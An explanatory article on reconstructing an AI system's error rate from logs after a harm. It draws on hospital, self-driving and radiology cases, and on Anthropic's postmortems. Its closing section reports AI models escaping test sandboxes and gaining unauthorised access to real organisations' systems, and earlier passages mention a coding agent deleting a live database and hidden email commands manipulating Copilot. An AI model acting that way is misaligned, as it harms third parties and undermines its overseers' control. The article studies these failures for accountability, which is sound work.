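# Reconstructing an AI system's error rate from its logs after harm has occurred

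## What has to be found out after a harm

Reconstructing an AI system's error rate means working out from stored records how often the system went wrong over some past period. People usually attempt this after an incident, meaning an event, most often a harm, that starts an investigation. They work mainly from the log, the stored record of the system's inputs, outputs and actions, with the time and model version of each. An error is an output that breaks a written standard, whether or not it harmed anyone. The error rate is the number of errors divided by the number of occasions on which the system could have made one (the denominator). Investigators need the rate because they can seldom tell from an incident alone whether the system failed once or had been failing unnoticed for months.

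In 2025, the Erlanger Baroness hospital in Chattanooga, Tennessee, was using Sentri7, an AI-based program from the Dutch company Wolters Kluwer that looks for missing drugs in hospital records. Around 30 June, colleagues of a nurse anaesthetist saw him slurring his words and swaying with his eyes closed on duty. He failed a drug test and lost his job. He then told state investigators that he had been taking leftover fentanyl since March, once or twice a week at first and daily by June. The software had raised no alarm. The public account of the case, CBS News' *At a Tennessee hospital, a nurse stole fentanyl and AI missed it*, is based on a disciplinary order from the state's Board of Nursing.

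The hospital reviewed four months of the nurse's dispensing records and found about five instances in which Sentri7 had not flagged missing drugs, along with other mismatches between dispensing and waste records that it should have flagged. The nurse's own account implies more thefts than that, since even one a week from the end of March to the end of June would total 13. The published findings also cover only this nurse's records and include no figure for how often the software missed thefts by other staff or at other hospitals.

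The proposed explanations imply very different numbers of misses. The board wrote that Sentri7 was in an "initial learning phase" at Erlanger, which would confine the misses to one hospital's first months. A Wolters Kluwer executive, speaking in general terms, told reporters that the product has no such phase. A pharmacist at Johns Hopkins suggested that such software works less well in operating rooms, where staff dispense and chart drugs differently. If so, any hospital relying on it there could have the same gap. A consultant suspected user error. Nobody has published the count that would help to choose between these explanations.

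### A freak event or a steady rate

Someone who sees a single harm at the bedside cannot tell which of two explanations is right. The error behind it may be so rare that the system might not repeat it for years. Or the system may have a low and steady error rate, one that stays the same over the period apart from chance variation. In that case, most errors do no harm and go unnoticed until one hurts somebody.

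A one-off error and a steady error rate call for different warnings. After a one-off error, the hospital owes one patient an explanation. If the rate was steady, other patients also received wrong outputs, and perhaps so did the patients of every other customer using the software. American hospitals must report lost or stolen drugs confidentially to the Drug Enforcement Administration, but CBS News found no requirement to report malfunctions of the monitoring software to anyone. ECRI, a patient-safety organisation, has since begun accepting voluntary reports of AI errors from health-care providers (Taylor, 2026, *ECRI expands reporting network to AI errors*).

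Responsibility also depends on whether the error was isolated. Attention falls on whoever relied on a single bad output, such as the clinician who signed the document, but it shifts to the people who chose the system, ran it and received the early complaints if similar outputs continued for months.

The repair differs most of all, and Waymo's driverless taxis are a well-documented example. On 22 September 2025, one of them drove around a stopped school bus in Atlanta while children were getting off. The press reported it, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road-safety regulator, opened an investigation based on that one event. NHTSA's opening notice, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), explains that the system had passed 100 million miles of driving in July and was adding about two million a week, so "the likelihood of other prior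 similar incidents is high."

*Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that by late January 2026 cameras on the Austin school district's buses had recorded 23 illegal passes by Waymo cars, and that Atlanta's schools had recorded nine since May 2025. Waymo recalled the software on 3,067 vehicles, an estimated 100% of which had the defect, so correcting one car's behaviour at one junction would not have fixed the problem.

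The regulator's word "prior" is less well supported. In its filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo traced the behaviour to a software release of 20 August 2025, broadly deployed in mid-September, and dated the first known event to 22 September, the day of the Atlanta film. If that is right, nearly all of the 100 million miles came before the fault existed and are of little use in estimating how often it occurred. Atlanta's count starts in May, which seems inconsistent with Waymo's dating, though the district's total does not include a date for each violation.

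### An invented hospital

In real cases like these, the true number of errors remains unknown, which makes it harder to judge methods against them. The following case is invented so that the true number is fixed from the start.

A hospital uses an AI assistant to write discharge summaries, the documents that tell patients and their doctors what treatment to continue at home. The assistant writes 1,000 a day for 200 days, or 200,000 in all. Of these, 200 contain a wrong dose, an error rate of 0.1%, but nobody knows the total. Pharmacists file 24 tickets about wrong doses and nurses file 19 reports. Two summaries appear in both sets, so staff have caught errors in 24 + 19 − 2 = 41 different summaries. Whoever handles each ticket or report corrects the dose and closes it as a one-off. An investigation begins only after a wrong dose harms a patient.

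Of the 200 errors at the hospital, 41 were caught cases, errors that someone noticed and recorded before the investigation. The other 159 were uncaught errors. The catch probability, the chance that someone notices and records a given error in ordinary use, is 41 in 200, or 20.5%.

The investigators know none of these totals. They have a harmed patient, closed complaints in two departments, and a log. They don't yet know the log's coverage, which is the share of the system's real activity that it contains.

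### The arithmetic of rare errors

The basic quantity is the expected count, the average number of errors that a given rate would produce:

expected count = error rate × number of outputs

At 0.1%, a day's 1,000 summaries have an expected count of 1, and the full 200,000 have an expected count of 200. Large volumes turn reassuring rates into regular events. Waymo's chief safety officer said that its cars safely handle "thousands of school bus encounters weekly", a statement carried in CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*. At 2,000 encounters a week, a failure rate of 0.1% would mean two illegal passes every week. (The real rate does not follow from dividing Austin's violations by that figure, because the encounters are national and the violations come from one city.)

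Actual error counts vary around the expected count. If errors are rare and occur independently, the chance of seeing none is about e^(−expected count), where e is about 2.718. Suppose that the morning after the harm, a manager checks all 1,000 of the previous day's summaries and finds every dose correct. If the expected count is 1 per day, the chance of a day without errors is e^(−1), or 37%, even while the fault continues. Over a week, the expected count is 7, and the chance of seeing no errors falls to 0.09%.

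An observed count is therefore consistent with a range of possible rates, which statisticians usually give as a 95% interval. The procedure for calculating this interval produces a range that contains the true value in at least about 95% of repeated uses. For one harm in 200 days, the lower end is 0.025, the expected count at which there would be only a 2.5% chance of one or more harms. The upper end is 5.6, the expected count at which there would be only a 2.5% chance of one harm or fewer. A single harm is thus consistent with rates from about one harm in forty 200-day periods to more than five in each period.

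The 95% describes how often the procedure is right over many uses, not the probability that this particular range is right. After an incident, the range can also miss the true value more than 5% of the time, because nobody would have calculated it if no harm had occurred. If the true expected count were 0.01, for example, every investigation would produce a range that misses it.

Bayes' rule gives a way to compare two explanations directly. It starts from the odds that an investigator would have given them beforehand, and multiplies those odds by how much more probable the evidence is under one explanation than under the other:

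odds after the evidence = odds before × (chance of the evidence if the rate is steady ÷ chance of the evidence if the event was a freak)

Here "steady" means 200 expected errors in the 200 days, and "freak" means one expected error. Suppose, for illustration, that one wrong dose in 200 leads to a recognised harm. The chance of exactly one harm is the expected number of harms × e^(−expected number of harms). If the rate is steady, the expected number is 1 and the chance is 37%. If the error was a freak, the expected number is 0.005 and the chance is about 0.5%. Exactly one harm is therefore about 74 times as probable if the rate is steady.

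The conclusion still depends on how likely the investigator thought the steady rate was before the harm. An investigator who gave it a 1% chance should now give it about 43%, while one who gave it 50% should now give it nearly 99%. If the first investigator then learns of the manager's clean day, which has a 37% chance under the steady rate and a 99.5% chance otherwise, the 43% drops to about 22%. Two careful people with the same evidence can therefore disagree, and reading a few more summaries at random may do more to settle the disagreement than arguing about the incident.

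In the hypothetical hospital, the two departments already have better evidence. If only one error were expected in 200 days, the chance of 41 separate caught cases would be almost zero, so anyone who combined the departments' records would immediately reject the explanation that the error was a freak event. The records don't directly give the total number of errors, because 41 caught cases could come from 50 errors that staff nearly always notice or from several thousand that they nearly always miss.

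### Monitoring, testing and the search for a cause

Live monitoring checks a system's outputs as the system produces them, so that someone can intervene. Waymo's field monitoring detected the event of 22 September, and in October its engineers were analysing a rise in such events. Live monitoring can stop further errors, but it doesn't show how many it missed before the first alert. Sentri7 was also a live monitor, though of staff rather than software, and investigators had to audit old records to find out what it had missed.

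Testing before release measures performance on cases the testers assembled. Knight, May and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting drug diversion in health-system data using machine learning and advanced analytics*, tested Sentri7, then called Flowlytics; Knight worked for the company that owned it at the time. On an initial sample, the model flagged 96.6% of high-risk transactions (its sensitivity) and left 95.9% of the rest unflagged (its specificity). The team then ran it on 27.9 million drug transactions by about 20,800 clinicians, including 22 nurses whose thefts the hospitals had already discovered. It flagged all 22, on average 160 days before the hospitals caught them.

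That result is weaker than it sounds. The test counted a nurse as detected on the date of the software's first high-risk flag for that nurse. The clinicians averaged about 1,340 transactions each. If the specificity of 95.9% carried over to the larger data, an honest clinician with that many transactions would collect about 55 false flags, and would almost certainly collect at least one. Four of the nine first flags at one health system fell in January 2015, the first month of its data, as one would expect if flags were common.

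The 22 thieves had also all been caught by older methods, so the test gave no information about thieves nobody had caught. All 22 were nursing staff, whereas the Erlanger thefts took place in anaesthesia. A good test score therefore doesn't show how many cases the system missed in a particular hospital's surgery centre.

Finding the technical cause of an error is a separate task from counting errors, and NHTSA kept the two apart in its questions to Waymo. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) asked for the number of times each vehicle had encountered a stopped school bus, which is the denominator of the error rate, and for the date and software version of every known incident. It asked about causes in separate questions.

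Waymo's recall filing attributed the illegal passes to software that judged the car to be in the bus's way and moved it on. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), from the federal accident investigation board (NTSB), gives a preliminary account of another pass in Austin on 12 January 2026, after the update. The Waymo car stopped for a bus and asked a remote human assistant whether it was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. A rate of illegal passes has to include that event whatever its cause.

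Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reported that NHTSA opened a new query covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles in November 2026 because most of the incidents had come after the company declared the fix complete. Waymo may well have removed the cause it found, but finding out whether the violation rate fell, and by how much, requires comparing violations per school bus encounter before and after the update.

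## What counts as an error, and out of how many chances

Anyone comparing Waymo's violations per school bus encounter must first define "violation" and "encounter." Careful analysts could disagree about how to count a car that creeps past the stop arm and then halts, or a bus on the far side of a divided road. The hospital's investigators face similar choices about doses and summaries. If they make those choices after reading the logs, they can shift the error rate without noticing.

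### A standard fixed in advance

A workable standard for the invented hospital would be to count a summary as wrong if the amount or frequency of any drug in it differs from the patient's final discharge order. Readers would then know which two documents to compare. The unit is the summary, so one with two wrong doses counts once. Under a looser standard, such as "an inappropriate dose", each reader would have to decide what is appropriate, and a reader's judgment can drift over several hundred documents.

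The investigators should test the wording of the standard on hard cases before they open the logs, because afterwards they will know which wording makes the system look better. Suppose a patient's summary gives the methotrexate dose as 10 mg daily, but a line near the end correctly gives it as 10 mg once a week. Daily methotrexate can kill, and the patient may stop reading before the correct dose. Under the standard above, the summary contains an error, though a reader who judged the whole document might accept it.

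An unclear order is harder to classify. If the doctor wrote "5–10 mg" and the assistant put 10 mg, the summary matches one reasonable reading of the order. The doctor may later explain that she meant 5 mg, but the assistant didn't have that explanation when it wrote the summary. Investigators can put such summaries in a separate class and calculate the error rate with and without them. They can also ask whether the assistant should have flagged the ambiguity, but that question needs its own standard and count.

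A wrong dose in a summary counts as an error even if nobody acts on it, as when a pharmacist notices that a sedative dose has been doubled and disregards the summary. Leaving such cases out would make the error rate depend on how alert the summaries' readers were. An investigator who counted only recognised harms would find one error, instead of 200, in the hospital's 200,000 summaries.

The other two choices matter less. Suppose that 20 of the 200 wrong summaries correct themselves lower down, and that another 30 summaries rest on unclear orders. Leaving out the self-correcting ones gives 180 errors, or 0.09%. Keeping them and adding the unclear ones gives 230, or 0.115%. The investigators can publish both figures and let readers see how much depends on the definition. (The invented case's true total stays at 200, which includes the self-correcting summaries and leaves out the unclear orders.)

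### Grading how bad an error is

When a woman in England develops invasive cervical cancer, the cervical screening programme has specialists re-read her earlier smears and put each into one of three classes defined in *Cervical screening* (2024). A smear is "satisfactory" if the reviewers agree with the original report. It is "satisfactory with learning points" if the abnormality is visible only "with hindsight and full knowledge that this is a cancer case". It is "unsatisfactory" if the abnormality is so obvious that competent staff would have found it. The guidance lists examples of the middle class, such as a liquid-based sample with fewer than 50 abnormal cells.

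At least two senior consultants must agree before a smear is graded "unsatisfactory", and only that grade triggers the duty of candour, the obligation to tell patients that their care went wrong. The rule protects staff from a single harsh reviewer, but it also moves disputed smears into milder grades, so the number of "unsatisfactory" results is better treated as a minimum.

These classes combine how wrong a result was with how excusable it was. The hospital would do better to separate the two and grade each wrong dose by what could happen if someone followed it. Three grades would probably be enough: errors that could hardly affect the patient, those that could cause temporary harm, and those that could cause lasting harm or death. Whether harm occurred belongs in a separate column, because it depends partly on luck and on whether someone caught the error.

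*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) uses such a column in its catalogue of 487 publicly disclosed failures and weaknesses of AI agents, which are systems that act through software tools. The column separates two events that may both deserve a high grade for what could have happened. The registry records a coding agent's reported deletion of a live database in July 2025 as realised harm. It records a June 2025 demonstration that a crafted email could extract data from Microsoft 365 Copilot as a demonstrated capability, because nobody documented harm to a customer.

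### Two readers who cannot see each other's marks

Even experienced readers using the same scale can produce very different counts. Moshina, Gräwingholt and colleagues (2024), in *Digital breast tomosynthesis in mammographic screening*, asked five breast radiologists to re-read old screening images without telling them which women had later developed cancer. Among 91 images from women whose cancer appeared at the next screening round, one radiologist marked 16 as at least slightly suspicious and another marked 45. An investigation with a single reader would have produced only one count and could not have revealed this disagreement.

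Two readers should judge the same outputs separately, and the investigators should measure how often the readers agree. Raw agreement is misleading when errors are rare. Suppose two pharmacists read the same 1,000 randomly chosen summaries and each marks two as wrong, with no overlap. They agree on 996 summaries, or 99.6%, but on none of the errors.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that chance alone would produce:

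kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. For the two pharmacists above, kappa is about 0. A more useful trial would use a set with many suspected errors. Suppose the pharmacists read 200 summaries from such a set. Both mark 30 as wrong, the first alone marks 10 more, the second alone marks 6 more, and neither marks the other 154. They agree on 184 of the 200, or 92%. The first marks 20% of the set and the second 18%, so chance agreement is 0.20 × 0.18 + 0.80 × 0.82 = 69.2%. Kappa is (0.92 − 0.692) ÷ (1 − 0.692), or 0.74.

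The 16 disagreements are worth reading closely, because they usually show where the standard is vague. If the investigators then change the standard's wording, they have to re-read what they have already graded. They should also report the level of agreement before any discussion, since readers agree more after talking a case over.

Measuring agreement between two readers works only if the second cannot see the first's marks. For the registry of agent failures, one curator settled the labels and a second person checked all 487 records with those labels in view, so Kumar and colleagues published no agreement statistic. This kind of check can catch omissions, but it cannot show whether someone starting afresh would have chosen the same labels.

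Language models used as readers have a similar weakness. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) reports that a model's score is less independent when the model has information about an earlier evaluation. The effect looked like a threshold, most clearly in OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which suggests that the presence of an earlier score matters more than its value. Investigators who use a model as a second reader should therefore withhold the first grade from it.

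### Hindsight

Knowing that a patient came to harm can change how a reader judges that patient's summary. Hindsight bias is the tendency to see a known outcome as more predictable than it was. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, traces the finding in people to work published in 1975 and cites a recent report of similar shifts in language models that compared clinical timelines.

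Austin (1997), in *Results of Blinded Rescreening of Papanicolaou Smears Versus Biased Retrospective Review*, argued that experts who re-examine a cervical smear for a lawsuit tend to over-read doubtful cells. They know that the outcome was bad, and they have more time than anyone has in routine screening. They also have no reason to worry about a false alarm, which in ordinary work could lead to unnecessary surgery.

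In breast screening, an interval cancer is one found between two screening rounds, after radiologists had passed a mammogram as negative. A radiologist can review that mammogram to judge whether the cancer was already visible. In Norway, six radiologists did this for 231 interval cancers, in a set of images that also included 117 cancers found at screening and 373 normal cases. *Influence of review design on percentages of missed interval breast cancers* (2005) compares four ways of conducting the review.

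| Review design | Interval cancers classed as missed (of 231) |
|---|---|
| Blinded, each radiologist alone | 46 (19.9%) |
| Blinded, in pairs | 54 (23.4%) |
| Informed, each radiologist alone | 83 (35.9%) |
| Informed, by consensus | 78 (33.8%) |

Individual radiologists counted 1.8 times as many missed cancers when they knew the outcome as when they were blinded to it. The suspicion score required for a miss had an even larger effect. If at least four radiologists had to score an image as "probably benign" or worse, 39 cancers counted as missed, but only three did when the required score rose to "probably malignant".

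Some of the extra misses found in an informed review may be real. A radiologist who knows where a tumour grew may spot a faint shadow that was on the earlier image. Informed review is better for finding out whether a sign was there, while blinded review is better for finding out whether someone doing ordinary work would have acted on it. The first question matters most for the hospital's standard, and a dose either matches the order or does not, so hindsight should have little effect on clear cases. It is a greater risk with unclear orders and severity grades, where a reviewer who knows about the harm has room to be strict.

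### Mixing in control cases

A reviewer who sees only bad outcomes knows there is something to find. Mixing in control cases, which are ordinary outputs with no known problem, removes that certainty. *Radiological review of interval cancers in Stockholm* (McCann, 1999) reports a direct test of this. Reviewers read 59 mammograms taken before interval cancers, mixed with 416 others, of which 390 showed no malignancy. Three reviewers classed 15%, 15% and 12% of the 59 as missed. In a review of the interval cancers alone, the figures were 27%, 27% and 25%.

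The reviewers also wrongly recalled 3%, 8% and 11% of the normal cases included as controls. Two of them flagged nearly as many interval cancers for the wrong reason, such as a mark in the wrong area, as for the right one. Without controls, an investigator cannot tell such a reader from a perceptive one. In the hospital, a reader who marked even 3% of correct summaries as wrong would add about 6,000 false errors to the 200 real ones.

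The Stockholm researchers also compared reviewers from the units that made the original readings with outside reviewers, and found no difference in how the two groups classified 103 cases. That is somewhat reassuring if an investigation has to use the hospital's own pharmacists. McCann warned against assuming that the result holds everywhere, partly because the internal reviewers may have known that outsiders were reviewing the cases too.

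Controls reduce the bias but may not remove it. In *A True Screening Environment for Review of Interval Breast Cancers*, Gordon, Borugian and Warren-Burhenne (2006) slipped 21 old mammograms into radiologists' daily work, with new identifiers and no more than one a day. The radiologists, who did not know about the review, flagged three of the 21 (14%), and those three counted as missed cancers. An earlier review had classed six of the same 21 (29%) as missed, even though it mixed in about 80 normal images for every 17 to 20 interval cancers. Its radiologists knew they were taking part in a special review. A difference of three images could easily be chance, but it is in the expected direction.

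Controls can also reveal a bad threshold. In the blinded part of their review, Moshina and colleagues counted an image as a miss if at least two of the five radiologists gave it a score of 2, "probably benign", or higher. That rule flagged 41 of the 110 images from women who later had cancer (37.3%) and 43 of the 90 images from women who did not (47.8%). The comparison is rough, because a mark on a cancer case was supposed to be at the site of the cancer, while a mark on a normal image could be anywhere. Even so, a rule that flags nearly half of normal images is a poor measure of missed cancers.

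When the same radiologists then learned the outcomes and discussed the cases, they classed only 18 of the 110 (16.4%) as missed. The informed review produced the lower figure because it required the radiologists to find something obvious at the site of the cancer. The researchers had also written the blinded definition after the event. A gap between informed and blinded readings is evidence of hindsight only if both use the same standard for a miss.

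For the hospital, this suggests removing the complaint, the closing note and any sign of harm from each of the 41 caught cases, then shuffling them among several hundred randomly drawn summaries. Readers should record their verdict before they learn what happened. Radiologists in *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?* followed that order, looking at each screening image before the later diagnostic one. With an automated reader, removing the outcome is safer than telling the reader to disregard it. Liu, Wei and colleagues found in *ExAnte* that language models often draw on later knowledge even when the prompt sets an explicit cut-off date.

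If an earlier review had no controls, investigators can still compare it with another review of similar design. After a controversy over Ireland's cervical screening, an expert panel re-read smears from women who had developed cancer and confirmed only 55.1% of the results that the programme had reported as negative. A ministerial statement in the Oireachtas, the Irish parliament (2019), cited a much larger English audit in which the figure was 51%. The comparison suggests that Irish screening was not unusually poor. It does not establish how many of the abnormalities a reader would have caught in ordinary work, since hindsight could have inflated the number found in both reviews. CervicalCheck's *Interval Cancer Report* recommended that future reviews of the Irish programme be anonymised and blinded, or run under an agreed legal framework.

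### Choosing the denominator

After defining the errors, the investigators have to decide what to divide the count by. The hospital's 200 errors in 200,000 summaries give a rate of 0.1% per summary. If each summary lists ten drugs and each faulty summary has one wrong dose, the rate is 0.01% per dose. Both figures are correct, but a vendor would probably cite the rate per dose and a plaintiff's lawyer the rate per summary.

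The most informative denominator is usually the number of times the error could have happened. If all 200 wrong doses had involved a blood thinner that only 10,000 of the 200,000 patients took, the error rate for those patients would have been 2%. The overall rate of 0.1% would have badly misled them, because it includes 190,000 patients who were never at risk. America's road-safety regulator applied the same reasoning when it asked Waymo for its cars' encounters with stopped school buses, since a car on an empty motorway has no chance to pass one illegally.

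A rate per task is useful when a system takes many steps to complete each task. If an agent has an independent 1% chance of error at each of 20 steps, about 18% of its tasks will contain at least one error. The operator can use a rate per user to estimate how many people it may need to contact. Neither replaces the rate per occasion, and converting between the rates depends on how the errors are spread across tasks and users.

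### One fault, five percentages

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) is an unusually detailed example. It describes three faults that degraded answers from the company's Claude language models in August and September of that year. One began on 5 August, when the company's systems started sending some requests for the Sonnet 4 model to servers set up for a version that could take in much longer texts.

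At first this affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, a routine change in how the company spread traffic across its servers raised the share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during the period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. The share of requests that were misrouted peaked at 0.18% on Amazon's cloud platform and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's.

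All five percentages describe the same fault. The 16% measures how bad it got, and the 30% measures how many programmers encountered it. An average across platforms would have hidden that Google's customers almost never did.

All five count misrouted requests rather than wrong outputs, so none is strictly an error rate. Anthropic wrote that the misrouting degraded responses, but also that its tests missed the problem partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. Some misrouted requests may therefore have produced acceptable answers. To count them, people would have had to judge the answers against a standard, but Anthropic's privacy rules limit engineers' access to conversations, especially those that users have not reported.

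The step from 0.8% of requests to 30% of users looks strange until one works through the arithmetic. If each request has the same chance of going wrong, independently of the others, then:

chance of at least one error = 1 − (1 − rate per request)^(number of requests)

If 0.8% of requests produce an error, a moderately active user who makes 50 requests has a 1 − 0.992^50, or 33%, chance of getting at least one. The chance is about 8% for a user who makes 10 requests and about 80% for one who makes 200.

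The similarity between this 33% and Anthropic's 30% does not confirm the calculation, because the rate changed during the period, users sent different numbers of requests, and the requests were not independent. Anthropic's routing was "sticky", so once the wrong server had handled a request, the same server was likely to handle the follow-ups.

Suppose the first request of a session determines which server handles the whole session, and 0.8% of sessions start on the wrong server. A user with 50 requests still has 0.4 of them misrouted on average, but the number of people harmed is different.

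| How the 50 requests are routed | Users with at least one misrouted | Average misrouted per affected user |
|---|---|---|
| Each request independently | 33% | 1.2 |
| Five sessions of 10 requests | 3.9% | 10 |
| One session of 50 requests | 0.8% | 50 |

Real routing was less rigid than this, but stickiness still concentrates the bad answers on fewer people without changing the rate per request. This may help explain the company's 30%. If each request had an independent 0.8% chance of being misrouted, a user who sent 500 requests would have had a 98% chance of meeting the fault at least once. Programmers can send hundreds of requests in a month, so a share as low as 30% seems to fit better with clustered errors. Anthropic did not publish the number of requests per user, which would settle this.

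Clustered errors also make complaints hard to interpret. Anthropic described the reports it received as confusing and contradictory, with some users having problems while others saw normal performance. Investigators need a log that links requests to users and sessions to work out both rates. They also have to account for the clustering, which makes a random sample of requests less informative than its size suggests.

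### Reports without a denominator

Often the public has only a count of complaints. One example is TruDi, a navigation system that shows surgeons where their instruments are during sinus operations. Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, announced in 2021 that it had added machine learning to the software. According to Reuters, the US Food and Drug Administration had received unconfirmed reports of seven malfunctions and one injury in about three years before the change, and has received unconfirmed reports of at least 100 malfunctions and adverse events since. According to those reports, at least ten people were injured between late 2021 and November 2025, most of them allegedly because the system showed surgeons the wrong location for their instruments.

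Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, replied that the reports show only that surgeons were using TruDi in operations where something went wrong. It said there was "no credible evidence to show any causal connection" between the device, its AI and the alleged injuries. Two patients who had strokes have sued, and Acclarent denies their allegations. Reuters noted that FDA reports may be incomplete and are not meant to establish causes.

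The increase is large even after allowing for time. Eight reports in three years is fewer than three a year, and 100 in about four years is 25 a year, roughly nine times as many. But the number of reports depends on three things:

reports = operations × errors per operation × chance that someone reports an error

If surgeons used the device three times as often after 2021, and hospitals or lawyers became three times as likely to report a problem, the number of reports would rise ninefold even if the error rate stayed the same. If use grew only slightly and reporting habits stayed the same, the device became far more dangerous. The published figures are consistent with both explanations, so they can't establish whether the error rate changed, but they are a good reason to ask the company how many operations surgeons performed with each software version.

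A registry that gathers reports from many sources has the same limitation on a larger scale. Kumar and colleagues began with 602 candidate reports and merged 115 duplicates, leaving 487 records. A generative AI agent itself acted in 336 of these, and 81 of the 336 (24%) involved realised harm. That percentage is a share of disclosed events, and runs in which an agent did its job are not disclosed. It therefore does not show how often agent failures hurt someone, or how often agents do harm overall.

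The 24% depends heavily on who publishes the records. In the full catalogue, 285 records come from research demonstrations and responsible disclosures, in which someone reports a weakness so that the maker can fix it. Only five of these involve realised harm. The other 202 records come from attacks and failures in real use, and 179 of them involve realised harm. Leaving out the single largest source raises the 24% to 31%, and leaving out the ten largest raises it to 40%, with no change in how dangerous the agents are.

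The counting unit also distorts the counts, because a malware campaign with thousands of victims gets one record, the same as a single deleted database. Kumar and colleagues, whose employer sells security products for agents, say that their counts cannot be used to estimate failure rates. They cite NASA's collection of voluntary aviation reports, which carries a similar warning about the total frequency of events. Investigators can still use such a registry when they write their standard, because it shows what kinds of failure to look for. In 92 of the 487 records, for example, the system failed without any attacker provoking it.

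## What the logs contain and what they miss

The hospital's investigators can use the assistant's log to count both its errors and the total number of summaries it produced, which a registry of failures would not let them do. For this to work, each entry must contain enough information to judge the summary, and the investigators must know which entries are missing.

### What a usable entry holds

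To apply the hospital's standard, a pharmacist has to compare each summary with the patient's discharge order as it stood when the assistant wrote the summary. If a doctor raised a dose an hour later, a correct summary would look wrong against the current order. The log has to include both the earlier order and the assistant's raw output. If doctors had corrected 50 of the 200 wrong doses before signing, and the hospital had kept only the signed versions, its log would show 150 errors.

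| What the entry should hold | What investigators lose without it |
|---|---|
| Full input, including any documents the system looked up | The means to check whether the output was right at the time |
| Raw output | Errors that someone corrected before filing |
| Tool calls and their results | Whether the model erred or a drug database gave it wrong data |
| Model and prompt version | Whether errors began with an update |
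| Time | The error rate for each week or month |
| What the user did next | Which errors someone caught and which went further |

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) sets out what investigators need to explain a harm involving an AI agent. The cause may lie in the system itself, such as its training data or standing instructions. It may also lie in the context, such as a web page with hidden commands, or in how the agent handled a task, as when it overlooks a crucial input. To test these possibilities, investigators need activity logs, documentation of the system, access to the system, and information about the agent's tools.

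The activity log should record the inputs and outputs of every component, including the scaffolding, which is the ordinary code that assembles the model's prompts and passes on tool results. If the scaffolding cuts off half of the error messages, a programming agent may fail to fix a bug because it never received the relevant messages. Someone who had only the full list would conclude that the agent had ignored them.

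Ezell and colleagues also ask for the exact model version, settings such as the temperature (which controls how much the answers vary), and the state of each tool before, during and after use. The log may omit some of this. For example, when an agent operates a browser, the stored screenshots may not show which data-collection policy the user accepted in an earlier session.

Emails containing hidden commands could manipulate Microsoft 365 Copilot. From the public advisories, Ezell and colleagues could not tell whether Copilot had failed to distinguish these commands from the user's own or had recognised them and complied anyway. To find out, an investigator would need the email, the intermediate prompts and the model's reasoning trace (the text in which it works through a task before acting), though the trace may not reflect what actually produced the output.

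This framework is for explaining incidents. To calculate an error rate, investigators need the same records for ordinary outputs, including the thousands that nobody complained about. Organisations have the least reason to keep records of those outputs.

### Errors outside the search and errors the reader missed

A search can miss an error because the output was never in the searched logs, which is a failure of coverage. It can also miss an error that was in the logs because the reader passed it as correct, which is a failure of sensitivity. If errors are about as common in the missing logs as in the rest, then:

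errors found = all errors × coverage × sensitivity

Suppose the hospital's investigators search a log that contains 70% of the 200 errors, using a reader that flags 90% of the real errors in it. They will find about 200 × 0.7 × 0.9 = 126. Of the other 74, 60 were not in the log and 14 were in it but missed by the reader. A perfect reader would recover only those 14.

Missing logs do not always distort the error rate. If 30% of the logs are lost but resemble the rest, the number of errors and the denominator fall in proportion, so the rate stays about right even though the total number of errors is too low. The rate can mislead when the gap coincides with the fault. If the missing summaries all came from one hospital ward, where another program gave the assistant doses in the wrong units, the log could be 95% complete and contain hardly any of the errors.

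Nobody can measure coverage from the log alone, because a missing entry may leave no trace in it. The hospital can count discharges in its patient-record system, which runs separately, and compare the two totals for each day, ward and software version. Comparing only the grand totals is riskier, since duplicate entries in one month can hide a gap in another. (In the invented case, the totals agree throughout, and the log contains all 200,000 summaries.)

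### Anthropic's widening search

Anthropic's 2026 reviews of its own tests are a rare public example of a company discovering a failure of coverage. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and reached another company's systems. Two days later, Anthropic began searching the transcripts (each the log of one run) of its cybersecurity evaluations, in which a Claude model tries to break into a fictional target.

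Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access. By 24 July, the company had found three incidents in which a model gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems. The incidents spanned six runs, four of which affected the same organisation, and the earliest dated from April. Anthropic managed to contact two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed the access.

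According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), staff monitored some high-risk evaluations, a few of them live, but generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts afterwards. Anthropic did not give the sample size. A random 10% sample would have had about a 53% chance of missing all six runs.

On 2 September, Casar (2026), a member of the US Congress, complained in a letter to Anthropic that it had not fully answered his earlier questions. He had asked what period, models and types of evaluation the 141,006 runs covered, and whether the company could now affirm that the three incidents were the only ones. He also asked whether anyone had collected network logs from the test environments. Such logs would be a useful check on the transcripts because they record outside connections independently.

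A week later, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. In its July review, the company had used AI agents to search the transcripts because there were so many and it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly. The search missed a set of transcripts in which the models also had internet access. Staff found the set in August while assembling material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. Even a reviewer better at spotting incidents would have missed the January one in July, because its transcript was outside the set under review.

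Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts, about 3,400 times as many. These included all transcripts from its Frontier Red Team, many evaluations unrelated to hacking, and records from the environments where it trains its models. A first scan for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or 1.9%, which Claude then read. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity.

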